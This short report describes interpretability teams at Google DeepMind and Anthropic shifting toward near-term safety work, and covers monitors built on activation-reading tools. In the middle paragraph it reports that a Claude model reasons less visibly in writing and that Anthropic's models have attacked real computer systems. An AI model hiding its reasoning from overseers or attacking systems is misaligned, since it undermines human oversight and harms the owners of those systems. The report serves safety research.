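Interpretability teams at two laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to specific safety problems on which it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly tried to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact. That team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

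However, the demand for looking inside models has grown. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic also needs to find the causes of particular incidents, such as attacks by its models on real computer systems. Someone investigating why a model acted as it did in one case needs an explanation that is correct for that case, but may not need weights that hold across all prompts.

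In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
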